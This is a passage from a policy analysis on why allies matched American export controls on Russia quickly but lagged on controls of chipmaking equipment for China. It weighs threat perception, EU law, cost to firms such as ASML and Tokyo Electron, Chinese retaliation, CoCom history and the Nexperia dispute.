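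The most complete control on chipmaking equipment depends mainly on one ally, the Netherlands. The Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. ASML, the only company that makes these machines, reported selling none to China from 2022 to 2024.

### Share of supply covered

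A better measure is the share of supply that the controls cover:

share of supply covered = sales by producers whose governments control the item ÷ sales by all producers outside the target country

The measure excludes the target's own producers, so it shows only how much room other countries have to backfill. The target's growing ability to supply itself needs a separate figure.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, put the combined American, Japanese and Dutch share of the equipment market at over 90 per cent. More recent estimates by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, give shares of world sales in 2024 by type of machine:

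| | United States | Japan | Netherlands | Three together | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | – | 17% | 79% | At least 96% | Very small |
| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 87% | 7% |
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | – | At least 88% | 11% |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for about 94 per cent (87 ÷ 93) of deposition supply outside China and about 99 per cent of dry etching supply outside China. The United States alone would cover about two-thirds of either market and almost none of the lithography market, so Japan and the Netherlands make a large difference. A fourth government could add little in these three fields.

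Market-share data are less good for the goods Russia wanted, but its pre-war imports allow a rough estimate. An American official put the coalition's share of all Russian imports at about half. China supplied 25 to 30 per cent of priority goods before the invasion, so the coalition supplied at most about 75 per cent of them. The coalition's 39 governments therefore covered perhaps half to three-quarters of Russia's supply, while three governments covered over 90 per cent of the supply of chipmaking equipment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first describes one country's purchases and the second describes world sales. Many producers of ordinary chips that sold little to Russia before the war could have sold it more, so the coalition's real coverage may have been lower.

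The equipment figures are also ceilings, because they count all of Tokyo Electron's deposition sales as covered, even though Japan controls only some of the company's machines and may license those. Current market shares can also understate the danger of backfill. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of some American-dominated fields because competing there cost too much for the likely return. American controls could have made entry worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the banned American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

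Controls on parts depend on more governments than controls on finished tools, because toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, and those suppliers are spread across more countries. For example, ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for its optics. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said Europe and Japan can replace many of the American parts that listed Chinese toolmakers can no longer buy, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

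China's own toolmakers also increased their share of its market from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, according to figures cited by the House committee. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a South Korean news report, says they account for about 23 per cent of new purchases by value and 35 per cent of installed equipment. Even controls covering all foreign supply would therefore stop less of China's chip production than they would have in 2022.

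### What China bought

China bought $49.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment industry's association. Its share of world purchases fell from 42 to 37 per cent because Taiwan and South Korea bought much more. TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026* reports Chinese purchases of $11 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 7 per cent more than a year earlier. These totals include purchases by foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

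The House committee collected sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Their combined revenue from China rose by 66 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion. Some of the companies said they had filled backlogged orders from China because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, so the increase does not measure the effect of weak controls.

Chinese customs data differ on who supplied the equipment because they record where each shipment started. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives the 2024 figure for Japan. KrASIA gives the figures for the United States, Singapore and Malaysia, along with growth rates that allow an estimate for 2024.

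| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment sold in China | – | $49.6bn | $49.3bn |
| Sales by the five largest toolmakers | About $23bn | $38bn | – |
| Shipped from Japan | – | $14.3bn | $6.4bn in January–June |
| Shipped from Singapore | – | About $4.9bn | $5.7bn |
| Shipped from Malaysia | – | Under $1.7bn | $3.4bn |
| Shipped from the United States | – | About $3bn | About $2bn |

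KrASIA also gives totals for 2020 to 2025 of more than $42 billion from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands.

The three American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, about nine times the value of direct shipments from the United States. They make many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia, so the fall of more than a third in direct American shipments in 2025 does not show that they lost the Chinese market.

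### Sales to restricted firms

The committee counted a Chinese company as restricted if it or a known parent was on the Entity List or on American lists of military-linked companies. Some of those lists limit investment rather than exports, so a sale to a restricted firm did not always need an American licence. The table shows sales in fiscal 2024 to firms that were restricted at the time. The approximate figures for revenue from China are calculated from the committee's totals and percentages.

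| Seller | Revenue from China | Sales to firms already restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American toolmakers | About $21bn | $0.79bn | 4% |
| ASML | About $12bn | $2.98bn | About 25% |
| Tokyo Electron | About $6bn | $1.23bn | 21% |
| All five | $38bn | $5.0bn | 13% |

ASML and Tokyo Electron sold $4.2 billion of equipment to these firms. If the two had sold them as small a share as the American companies did, the figure would have been about $0.7 billion. Weaker allied rules on named buyers therefore accounted for roughly $3.5 billion of sales in 2024, or 9 per cent of the five companies' sales to China.

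Only part of that was backfill. ASML's main products have no American competitor, so its sales did not replace lost American orders. The American firms' sales to already restricted buyers fell by 56 per cent, or about $1 billion, between 2022 and 2024. Tokyo Electron competes directly with those firms, so some of its $1.23 billion of sales in 2024 could have replaced the sales they lost. Craig Allen, then head of the US-China Business Council, complained in May 2024 that Europeans and Japanese "rejoice at the opportunity" to backfill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Continuing to 'Backfill' Items Under US Trade Controls on China*. The sales data support his complaint for some buyers, but American toolmakers made more than half of the five companies' sales to China.

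The other $33 billion went to firms that Washington had not restricted when they bought the equipment, though many were restricted soon afterwards. Companies that had been restricted by February 2025 provided 45 per cent of the revenue that ASML, Tokyo Electron, Lam and KLA earned from China over 2022 to 2024. In 2024 these buyers accounted for almost the same share of worldwide revenue at the American companies, Lam and KLA (20 per cent), as at the allied ones, ASML and Tokyo Electron (19 per cent).

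Lam's sales show how Chinese firms could buy equipment before the United States listed them. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to firms already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while those to firms restricted later, by February 2025, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies were buying on behalf of, or in place of, the restricted ones. Three large customers of all five toolmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, went onto the Entity List only in December 2024.

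The United States also licensed many sales to companies it had listed. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 and refused 27, and the rest were pending or returned. BIS had placed SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 under a fairly permissive licensing policy. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very unlikely to be advanced.

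China's purchases of ASML's older immersion machines may reflect both the delay in export controls and their narrow coverage. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. China took 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Just Security blames the slow Dutch rule for letting Chinese firms stockpile the older model. But the American rule covered these machines only when they were going to advanced factories. Even if the Dutch had copied it the day it appeared, ASML could still have sold them to factories making ordinary chips, and some of those factories may have used them to make advanced chips.

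Allied controls that fully matched the American lists would have affected only a small part of the $38 billion trade. The committee's proposal to restrict all equipment that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in modern factories, would affect far more, including sales that American companies can still make.

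## Do the threat and the law explain the difference?

Allied governments agreed on the danger from Russia but not from China. This explains much of the difference between the two efforts, though not which allies went furthest on chip controls. Missing legal powers explain less of the delay in chip controls, because Japan and the Netherlands eventually restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under existing laws. But they help explain why allied controls cover machines and rarely cover buyers or servicing.

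### An invasion and a forecast

The threat explanation is based on the assumptions that governments give up trade more readily for a visible danger than for a predicted one, and that they agree on controls more easily when they agree on the purpose. If so, allies should act together after an attack, but slowly and unevenly when the danger is a forecast.

The Russian case fits the prediction. The invasion gave every partner the same evidence on the same day, and the controls had the obvious purpose of stopping Russia from replacing the weapons it was losing in Ukraine. No comparable event preceded the controls on China. American officials argued that advanced chips would help China train AI models and design weapons in the years ahead. An ally could accept that China was arming and still doubt that restricting chip factories was urgent or would work.

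The allies' official documents from 2022 described China in very different terms. NATO's Strategic Concept, published in June, called Russia the most significant and direct threat to its members, but described China as a challenge to their interests, security and values. In December, while Washington was seeking matching chip controls, Japan's National Security Strategy called China an unprecedented strategic challenge and the greatest that Japan faced. South Korea's Indo-Pacific strategy, published the same month, called China a key partner for peace and prosperity.

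Since 2019, the European Commission had described China as a negotiating partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival at the same time. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed in 2023 that the Commission had not committed to any of the three. It also reported that the public in all but four EU countries saw China as an ally or a necessary partner. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had weakened Germany's new China strategy, which did not go as far as endorsing aggressive technology controls. Meanwhile, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had said that the United States would "not balance trade with national security".

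Geography explains part of the difference. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) point out that the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. They argue that NATO's growing concern about China comes largely from China's support for Russia. South Korea and Taiwan are much closer to the threat, but they worry about antagonising Beijing and being drawn into a war between China and the United States.

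### The weaker response to Crimea

The EU's response in 2022 can be compared with its response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014, because the target and the EU's sanctions law were the same. In 2014 the EU did not restrict dual-use exports until 31 July, and then only for military users and uses. In February 2022 it extended that ban to civilian buyers within two days of the American rule.

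Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration in 2014, described the earlier episode in written evidence to the UK Parliament in December 2022, which CSET published. The United States had created new rules on sales to Russian military users, including one for low-end chips that no international list covered. Wolf did not think any ally would have copied them, even with the legal power to do so. The allies also insisted on exempting existing contracts, which Wolf called a mistake. By 2016 it was clear that Russia would not honour the Minsk peace agreements, but Wolf doubted that allies would have backed a second round of measures, because Crimea "was too distant".

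The comparison between 2014 and 2022 is imperfect because in 2022 Washington had also spent a month preparing the controls with its partners and had offered them an exemption from its own rules. Still, hostility to Russia and a suitable law both existed in 2014, and the response was much weaker until Russia tried to take all of Ukraine.

### Hungary, Japan and the Netherlands

Some governments did not behave as their view of the threat would suggest. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister in 2022, did not regard Russia as an enemy and had visited Vladimir Putin in Moscow about three weeks before the invasion. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 members, so Hungary could have blocked the export ban. It allowed the ban, but a few months later it held up an embargo on Russian oil until it won an exemption for oil delivered by pipeline.

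Hungary's vote suggests that a coalition does not need every member to feel threatened. In the week of the invasion, a government that vetoed the ban would have been alone among its neighbours, and technology exports to Russia mattered much less to Hungary than Russian oil did. By contrast, a government reluctant to restrict chip exports to China has not been isolated, because many others have been reluctant too.

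Threat explains Japan's behavior less well. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its armed forces, yet it took 289 days to introduce chip controls on China and did not adopt a presumption of denial. It completed its controls on Russia, over a war in Europe, in only 22 days. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Japan also balked when Washington asked it to restrict sales to China of chemicals, a major Japanese export.

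Fear of China can make a government more cautious as well as more willing to act. Japan may want both to slow China's chip industry and to avoid provoking Beijing, which would explain why it restricted many machines without naming China. But this makes the argument from threat less useful, because fear that can lead to either strict or lenient controls cannot be used to predict which a government will choose.

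The Netherlands, by contrast, faces no direct threat from China, yet its ban on selling extreme-ultraviolet machines there, in place since 2019, is probably the most important allied control. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit chip technology exports only "under significant duress". This suggests that the Dutch acted more because of American pressure than out of fear of China.

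### How EU law bound 27 countries on Russia

Officials can refuse an export only if the law gives them the power. If this explains the difference, we would expect allies to act quickly where they have that power and leave gaps where they do not. EU law seems at first to support this explanation strongly, because the EU used one kind of law for Russia and another for chips.

The EU adopted its Russia ban in two steps on 25 February 2022. The member governments, meeting as the Council of the European Union, first adopted a foreign-policy decision, which required unanimity. They then adopted a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to turn such a decision into economic sanctions. An EU regulation binds companies directly, so no national parliament had to pass a law first.

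Sanctions law also let the Council restrict services. The regulation banned technical assistance for the controlled goods, which it defined to include repair, maintenance and spoken advice. With a few exceptions, a German engineer could no longer repair a controlled machine in a Moscow factory. The EU therefore already had a legal tool for restricting such servicing, which its members have left largely unrestricted in China.

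Chipmaking equipment falls under the EU's dual-use law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2021), which rests on the Union's powers over trade. The law's common control list mostly copies what governments agree in the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) acknowledged that the EU had little power to go further on its own.

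Under Article 9 of the regulation, a member country can control an unlisted item on its own, as the Netherlands did. It notifies the Commission, which publishes the control in a compilation of national lists. Article 10 then allows other members to require licences for the same item from their own exporters. The law firm Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) calls such controls "transmissible".

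The Commission published the first compilation in October 2023 and soon found problems with the system. Countries did not have to consult one another before adopting a control, and they could not easily learn whether others had followed. Some countries had no basis in national law for adopting Article 9 controls. Others could not publish a control copied from another country, so officials had to notify exporters one at a time and could miss some.

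Exporters can also get around national lists through the single market. Spain adopted controls on quantum computing in May 2023. A Spanish company that cannot get a licence to export a quantum component to China may still sell it to a customer in another EU country. If that country has no similar control, the customer can legally send the component on to China.

By 2025 several members had national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. They included France, which in February 2024 had restricted equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components, the National Law Review reports. The Commission recommended closer coordination in April 2025, but all its proposed measures were voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists*.

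The members then acted together, telling the Commission on 23 May 2025 that all of them had accepted commitments to control additional items. This allowed the Commission to add the items to the common list under powers the regulation had delegated to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) made the additions and took effect on 15 November. Although all 27 members agreed, the process took 176 days, partly because the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains.

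| | Sanctions law (Russia) | Dual-use law (chipmaking equipment) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | Article 215, on sanctions | Article 207, on trade policy |
| Who must agree | All 27 governments | One government for a national list; all 27 for the route used in 2025 |
| Naming a country or company | Possible | Common list applies to all countries outside the EU, with no list of buyers |
| Repair and maintenance | Banned for the controlled goods, with exceptions | Controls on technical assistance for weapons-related uses |
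| Time taken | 2 days after the American rule | 176 days after members told the Commission they agreed |

The choice of law therefore explains some of the difference in speed within the EU. It explains less about the Netherlands, which could use Article 9 without waiting for anyone, and nothing about Japan, which acted under its own law.

Article 9 allows outright bans as well as licence requirements, according to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, so it did not force the Dutch to decide case by case either. Lithuania used it in June 2023 to prohibit exports of goods such as aircraft engines and machinery, to make it harder for other countries to wage war on Ukraine. The Dutch government could have imposed a stricter rule on chipmaking equipment but chose a more flexible one.

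### Missing powers or missing will

Wolf, in his evidence to Parliament, put more weight on the law. He wrote that before 2022 allies were "reluctant to, or did not have the legal authority to" control items outside the international lists. With rare exceptions, they could regulate only listed items and goods meant for weapons of mass destruction. He urged them to give officials broad powers to control other items, other uses and named buyers without needing new legislation or sanctions each time.

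Wolf also saw a difference in licensing. The partners had agreed on a common policy of denial for Russia, whereas the normal rule since the Cold War had been "national discretion", under which each government decided for itself. Wolf wanted similar applications to get similar answers, without giving allies a veto over one another's licences.

In its 2025 survey of allies' legal powers, CSIS found instead that allies could generally restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for an international body, as Japan had done under its 1949 law. CSIS therefore concluded that a lack of legal powers could not fully explain the delay, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also mattered. It left open whether allied reluctance or poor American diplomacy was more to blame.

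The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wolf wrote before Japan and the Netherlands had acted, and their controls showed that he had understated allies' ability to control items. His point about buyers and uses has held up better. CSIS found that allies' powers to restrict named buyers were still much weaker than those of the United States, which matches the gaps in the Dutch and Japanese controls.

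But governments can change their laws, and some have not used the powers available to them. EU members may require a licence when an exporter merely suspects that an unlisted item will go into weapons. According to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), 16 members had adopted this rule by May 2026, including Belgium, which had adopted it only in part. The Netherlands, Germany and France had not. Adopting it would have been an easy way for these three governments to widen their powers, though it would not stop sales to a factory making ordinary phone chips.

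Other governments have found or created the legal powers they wanted. South Korea used its catch-all rule to restrict ordinary goods for Russia. It has also repeatedly used a law on protecting industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when there was no direct link to weapons, according to an industry report that CSIS cites. China has passed at least five laws since 2020 to build up its own tools for economic pressure, including powers over foreign buyers and goods made abroad.

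Enforcement capacity is a weaker explanation. Wolf complained that few prosecutors outside the United States had experience with export control cases, and that most companies he knew did not fear foreign penalties enough. But the customs officers and prosecutors responsible for enforcing chip controls on China also had to enforce the Russia controls, which covered far more goods.

### Why the EU did not use sanctions law on China

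The EU could have restricted sales to Chinese chipmakers through sanctions, as it had for Russia. The practical obstacles were small. The Commission's white paper describes the Russia export bans as technically similar to dual-use controls, and companies apply for permission under the same procedures. The EU had also used sanctions against China before, listing Zhu Hailun, a former Chinese official, under its human rights sanctions in March 2021 (European Parliament, 2021).

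The political obstacle was much larger. All 27 governments would have had to name China as the target and state what it had done. The Russia regulation responds to "Russia's actions destabilising the situation in Ukraine". A Chinese foundry that makes phone processors has done nothing comparable, and the American case against it rests largely on what its chips might later make possible. Governments would also have struggled to say what China must do to have the sanctions lifted, since the objection was to its technical progress.

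A dual-use control avoids these questions. The Dutch government could cite its own public security and require a licence for every destination outside the EU without accusing any country. But, as the Commission noted in its white paper, a country acting alone faces pressure from allies that want stricter controls and threats from the country whose purchases it restricts.

The legal explanation therefore depends partly on the threat explanation. The EU could use its strongest export powers against Russia because its member governments agreed that Russia had to be stopped, but it cannot use them against China while any one of them disagrees.

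### CoCom's shared enemy

Agreement on the threat was not enough to make CoCom work smoothly. Almost all its members belonged to NATO or were allied with the United States in Asia, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them of the danger of war. Their trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 per cent of their total trade. They also met regularly in Paris, and their decisions applied to all members at once, which avoided delays like those that let China stockpile equipment in 2023.

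Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow list. Disputes grew as Washington tried to widen it. In the 1970s the Defense Department shifted its focus from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, which was harder to separate from civilian business. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict personal computers, including models with common commercial uses.

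Members, including the United States, also asked for more and more exceptions, and by the 1970s there were thousands a year. The United States allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles.

In the best-known leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales by saying that the machines only slightly exceeded the CoCom limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

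The Defense Department estimated that Soviet spying, smuggling and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The allies quarreled over the Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The Soviet threat brought these governments together and kept them talking for decades, but they still disagreed about how much trade each should give up.

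The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse*, a student essay from April 2026, credits CoCom with helping preserve the American technological lead. It attributes this success to a shared view of the Soviet threat, American economic power and control of key technologies. Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical of what CoCom achieved, but they too expect coordination to be harder now because allies see China so differently.

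### Where the CoCom analogy is weak

CoCom tried to control many products that companies in several countries could make. By the 1980s it was restricting personal computers sold in ordinary shops. A smuggler today can carry AI chips in a shoebox, but advanced lithography machines come from only one or two companies and are far harder to divert. CoCom's leaks are therefore a better guide to controls on chips, for both Russia and China, than to controls on the most advanced machines.

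Lind and Mastanduno concede that the United States and its closest allies dominate chip technology, and that CoCom plausibly helped the West keep its lead. They cite Maurice Mountain, a former director of the Defense Department's export control work, who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. If Washington's aim is to stay a few years ahead of China, a similar result would be a success.

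Lind and Mastanduno argue that China will adapt better than the Soviet Union did. Soviet factories struggled to copy and spread the technology they obtained, because managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from innovation. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have mastered solar panels and batteries, and Huawei has hired former employees of ASML and American toolmakers to develop its own machines. This is a good reason to expect the controls to become less effective over time. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation, but the successes they cite, such as Huawei's 2023 phone, cannot show how far China would have got with unrestricted access to foreign equipment.

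With so few suppliers, smuggling is easier to prevent, but each supplier's government has more power to limit the controls. CoCom could tolerate a reluctant member that made nothing important. The United States has no other ally to turn to if the Netherlands refuses to stop ASML from servicing machines in China.

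## Do cost, retaliation and American pressure explain the difference?

Cost and American pressure fit more of the cases than threat or law does. Allied companies had far more to lose in China than in Russia, and Washington seldom threatened the Netherlands or Japan over chipmaking equipment the way it had threatened those outside the Russia coalition. Chinese retaliation explains less of the early delay, because most of it came after the allies had decided what to restrict, but it has since given them good reason to be cautious.

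### What the allies sold to Russia and China

If cost explains the difference, governments should match American controls when little trade is at stake and resist when a lot is. Customs statistics for 2021, the last full year before the invasion, broadly support this:

| Exporter | Share of goods exports going to Russia | Share going to China |
|---|---|---|
| EU (exports outside the Union) | About 4% | About 10% |
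| Japan | About 1% | About 22% |
| South Korea | About 1.5% | About 25% |
| Taiwan | Under 0.5% | About 42%, including Hong Kong |

Japan sold China roughly twenty times as much as it sold Russia. Chip controls would have covered only a small part of that trade, but Beijing could retaliate against any of it.

These totals do not explain the Dutch position. China buys only a few per cent of Dutch exports, yet the Dutch government openly opposes the MATCH Act, the bill that would give allies a deadline to match American controls. Most of the potential Dutch losses would fall on one company, ASML.

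China's share of ASML's machine sales doubled from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, TrendForce reported. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said the company was delivering orders it had received in late 2022. With servicing included, China's share was 26.3 per cent in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML warns that more U.S. sanctions against China*. ASML's annual report (2025) puts that share at 36.1 per cent in 2024 and 29.1 per cent in 2025. In October 2026 ASML still expected about 20 per cent for the year, according to Zhang (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

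Tokyo Electron depended on China even more. China's share of its sales peaked at 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 27 per cent by early 2026, according to 凤凰网's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), a Chinese report based on Nikkei's figures. AllMind's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, gives 34.3 per cent for January to March 2025. The American company Lam Research's share was 43 per cent in the September quarter of 2025 and 35 per cent a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

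| China's share of sales | ASML | Tokyo Electron | Lam Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% (machines only) | – | – |
| 2023 | 26% | – | – |
| 2024 | 36% | 50% in April–June | – |
| 2025 | 29% | 34% in January–March | 43% in July–September |
| 2026 | About 20% (forecast) | 27% in January–March | 35% in July–September |

ASML's sales in China grew after the first Dutch controls took effect in September 2023, because the older machines that the Dutch list left out sold well. Based on the sales totals in ASML's *Financial performance*, sales in China were about €10.2 billion in 2024 and €9.5 billion in 2025. ASML therefore soon had more to lose from a second round of controls than it had from the first.

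### The cost of losing China has fallen

By 2026 the allied toolmakers needed China less. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit more than doubled to €5 billion (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Customers wanted more machines than ASML could make. In November, Chiang (2026) reported in *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong* that Tokyo Electron forecast its annual operating profit would grow by nearly 90 per cent.

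The Chinese market was also closing to them. In the year to March 2026, equipment sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell for the first time, by 12 per cent to ¥1.47 trillion, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Chinese factories must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the market for etching equipment from 10 per cent in 2021 to 37 per cent in 2025, according to 凤凰网.

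Dutch resistance did not weaken in 2026, as it should have if lost sales were the main reason for it. This suggests that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was sincere in putting sovereignty ahead of revenue. ASML still has a lot at stake. *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026), an analysis by the consultancy Capstone, estimates that the MATCH Act could cost the company up to $8 billion in Chinese revenue. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

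ASML would lose much less revenue by giving up servicing in China than by giving up machine sales there. The company sold €24.5 billion of machines in 2025, of which China bought 33 per cent, or about €8.1 billion. The 33 per cent excludes servicing and upgrades, although Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes it as a share of total sales. ASML's sales to China totalled €9.5 billion, which leaves roughly €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, or about 4 per cent of its worldwide sales. Only part of that came from the advanced factories that worry Washington most.

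The direct cost therefore poorly explains the Dutch refusal to restrict servicing. The indirect cost may be larger, because Chinese chipmakers that doubt ASML will maintain its machines have a reason to stop buying them.

### One large loser and many small ones

Suppose a control costs a country €8 billion a year in exports. If 8,000 companies lose €1 million each, few will spend much fighting it, because many can find other customers and each hopes that someone else will do the lobbying. A single company that loses the whole €8 billion can tell ministers exactly how much it is losing and point to the suppliers and jobs that depend on it. It also keeps all the benefit of any concession it wins.

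Governments have their own reasons to protect such a company. ASML is a source of Dutch influence, and its sales pay for the research that keeps it ahead. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls firms like it "national champions" and warns that the MATCH Act could shrink one such firm's market share while helping its Chinese competitors.

European losses from the Russia controls also ran to billions, but they were spread across many kinds of exporter in 27 countries. Governments tended to make exceptions where a large loss would have fallen on one industry or country. Japan, for example, kept selling cars to Russia, and Hungary kept importing Russian oil by pipeline.

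Concentration can also make a control easier to adopt. The Dutch government stopped exports of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China by refusing to license one company, ASML, which lost only future sales. Ending sales of older machines would take away business ASML already has.

### Europe's energy bill

The strongest evidence against the cost explanation is how much the confrontation with Russia cost Europe. Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's imported gas in 2021. As deliveries fell in 2022, gas prices rose to several times their earlier level, and European governments set aside hundreds of billions of euros to help households and companies, many times ASML's entire revenue from China.

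But governments did not choose to bear that cost when they adopted the export controls. The EU's February 2022 rules did not restrict purchases of Russian oil and gas, and Russia itself cut most of the gas deliveries. European leaders knew they were taking a risk, but not how large it would prove. They kept the controls and added new ones after the costs rose, which is the strongest evidence against the cost explanation. Governments will evidently bear very large costs when they think the danger is great enough, so any explanation based on cost must also consider the threat.

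### Miller's case that the chip coalition was durable

Six months after the October 2022 rule, Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, argued in *U.S. allies are on board for China chip tech controls after all* that the chip coalition looked unexpectedly durable. He thought it would hold because its members had kept costs low and shared them fairly evenly.

According to Miller, TSMC could no longer make certain AI chips for Chinese designers, but these had been a small part of its business, and customers were reportedly moving orders from Chinese foundries to Taiwan. Restricting equipment was politically easier for Japan than doubling defence spending. Few South Korean companies had been planning new investments in China anyway, and the Dutch defence ministry reportedly supported some restrictions. Miller added that American companies bore the largest losses, which made it easier to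 ask others to accept some too.

He was right that the coalition would last. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has withdrawn its controls, and the Dutch have extended theirs twice. Critics who judge the allies only by how far they lag behind Washington tend to overlook this.

But the coalition held together because its controls cost members little, and keeping those costs low limited what it could do. Miller expected Chinese buyers to switch to Dutch and Japanese tools where they could, and ASML's Chinese sales did rise sharply over the next two years. The Netherlands and Japan could afford to stay in because their rules still allowed most of those sales. His argument explains why they accepted the 2023 controls, but it does not show that they would accept a near-total ban on sales to advanced factories. If cost did decide the matter, they would probably resist one.

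Miller also wrote that Beijing had not retaliated and had concluded that its best strategy was "to play along", but events proved him wrong within four months.

### What Russia and China could withhold

Russia could retaliate mainly by cutting energy exports. That could do great harm to Europe in one winter but much less to Japan or South Korea, and Europe could replace much of the gas by buying from other countries. China can restrict exports of many products, including metals, magnets and cheap chips, and few of them have ready substitutes. China is also a large market for allied companies and a base for many of their factories.

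China first responded to the chip controls in May 2023, when it declared that the American memory chip maker Micron had failed a security review and barred operators of important infrastructure from buying its products, according to CSIS. In July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licenses, and in August, the first month under the new system, it exported almost none of either metal.

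China's later measures were broader. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States extended its equipment rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets containing them, regardless of the buyer's country. Carmakers and their suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States stopped some production lines within weeks. China announced wider rare-earth controls in October and paused them in November under a truce with the United States.

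Japan has faced the threat of Chinese retaliation more directly than most allies. In 2010 China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute over a collision at sea. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Both disputes concerned territory and security rather than chip controls, but they show that Beijing is willing to use trade against Japan and that Japan cannot avoid retaliation simply by keeping its chip rules mild.

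### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for car airbags, lighting and power systems. The chips are cheap, but carmakers cannot easily replace them because each substitute has to pass demanding safety tests. More than 70 per cent of Nexperia's chips are assembled, tested or packaged in China, according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026).

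In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, and in September 2025 the American 50 per cent ownership rule extended the restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. At the end of that month the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. Zhang Xuezheng lost his post as Nexperia's chief executive in early October, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights in the company.

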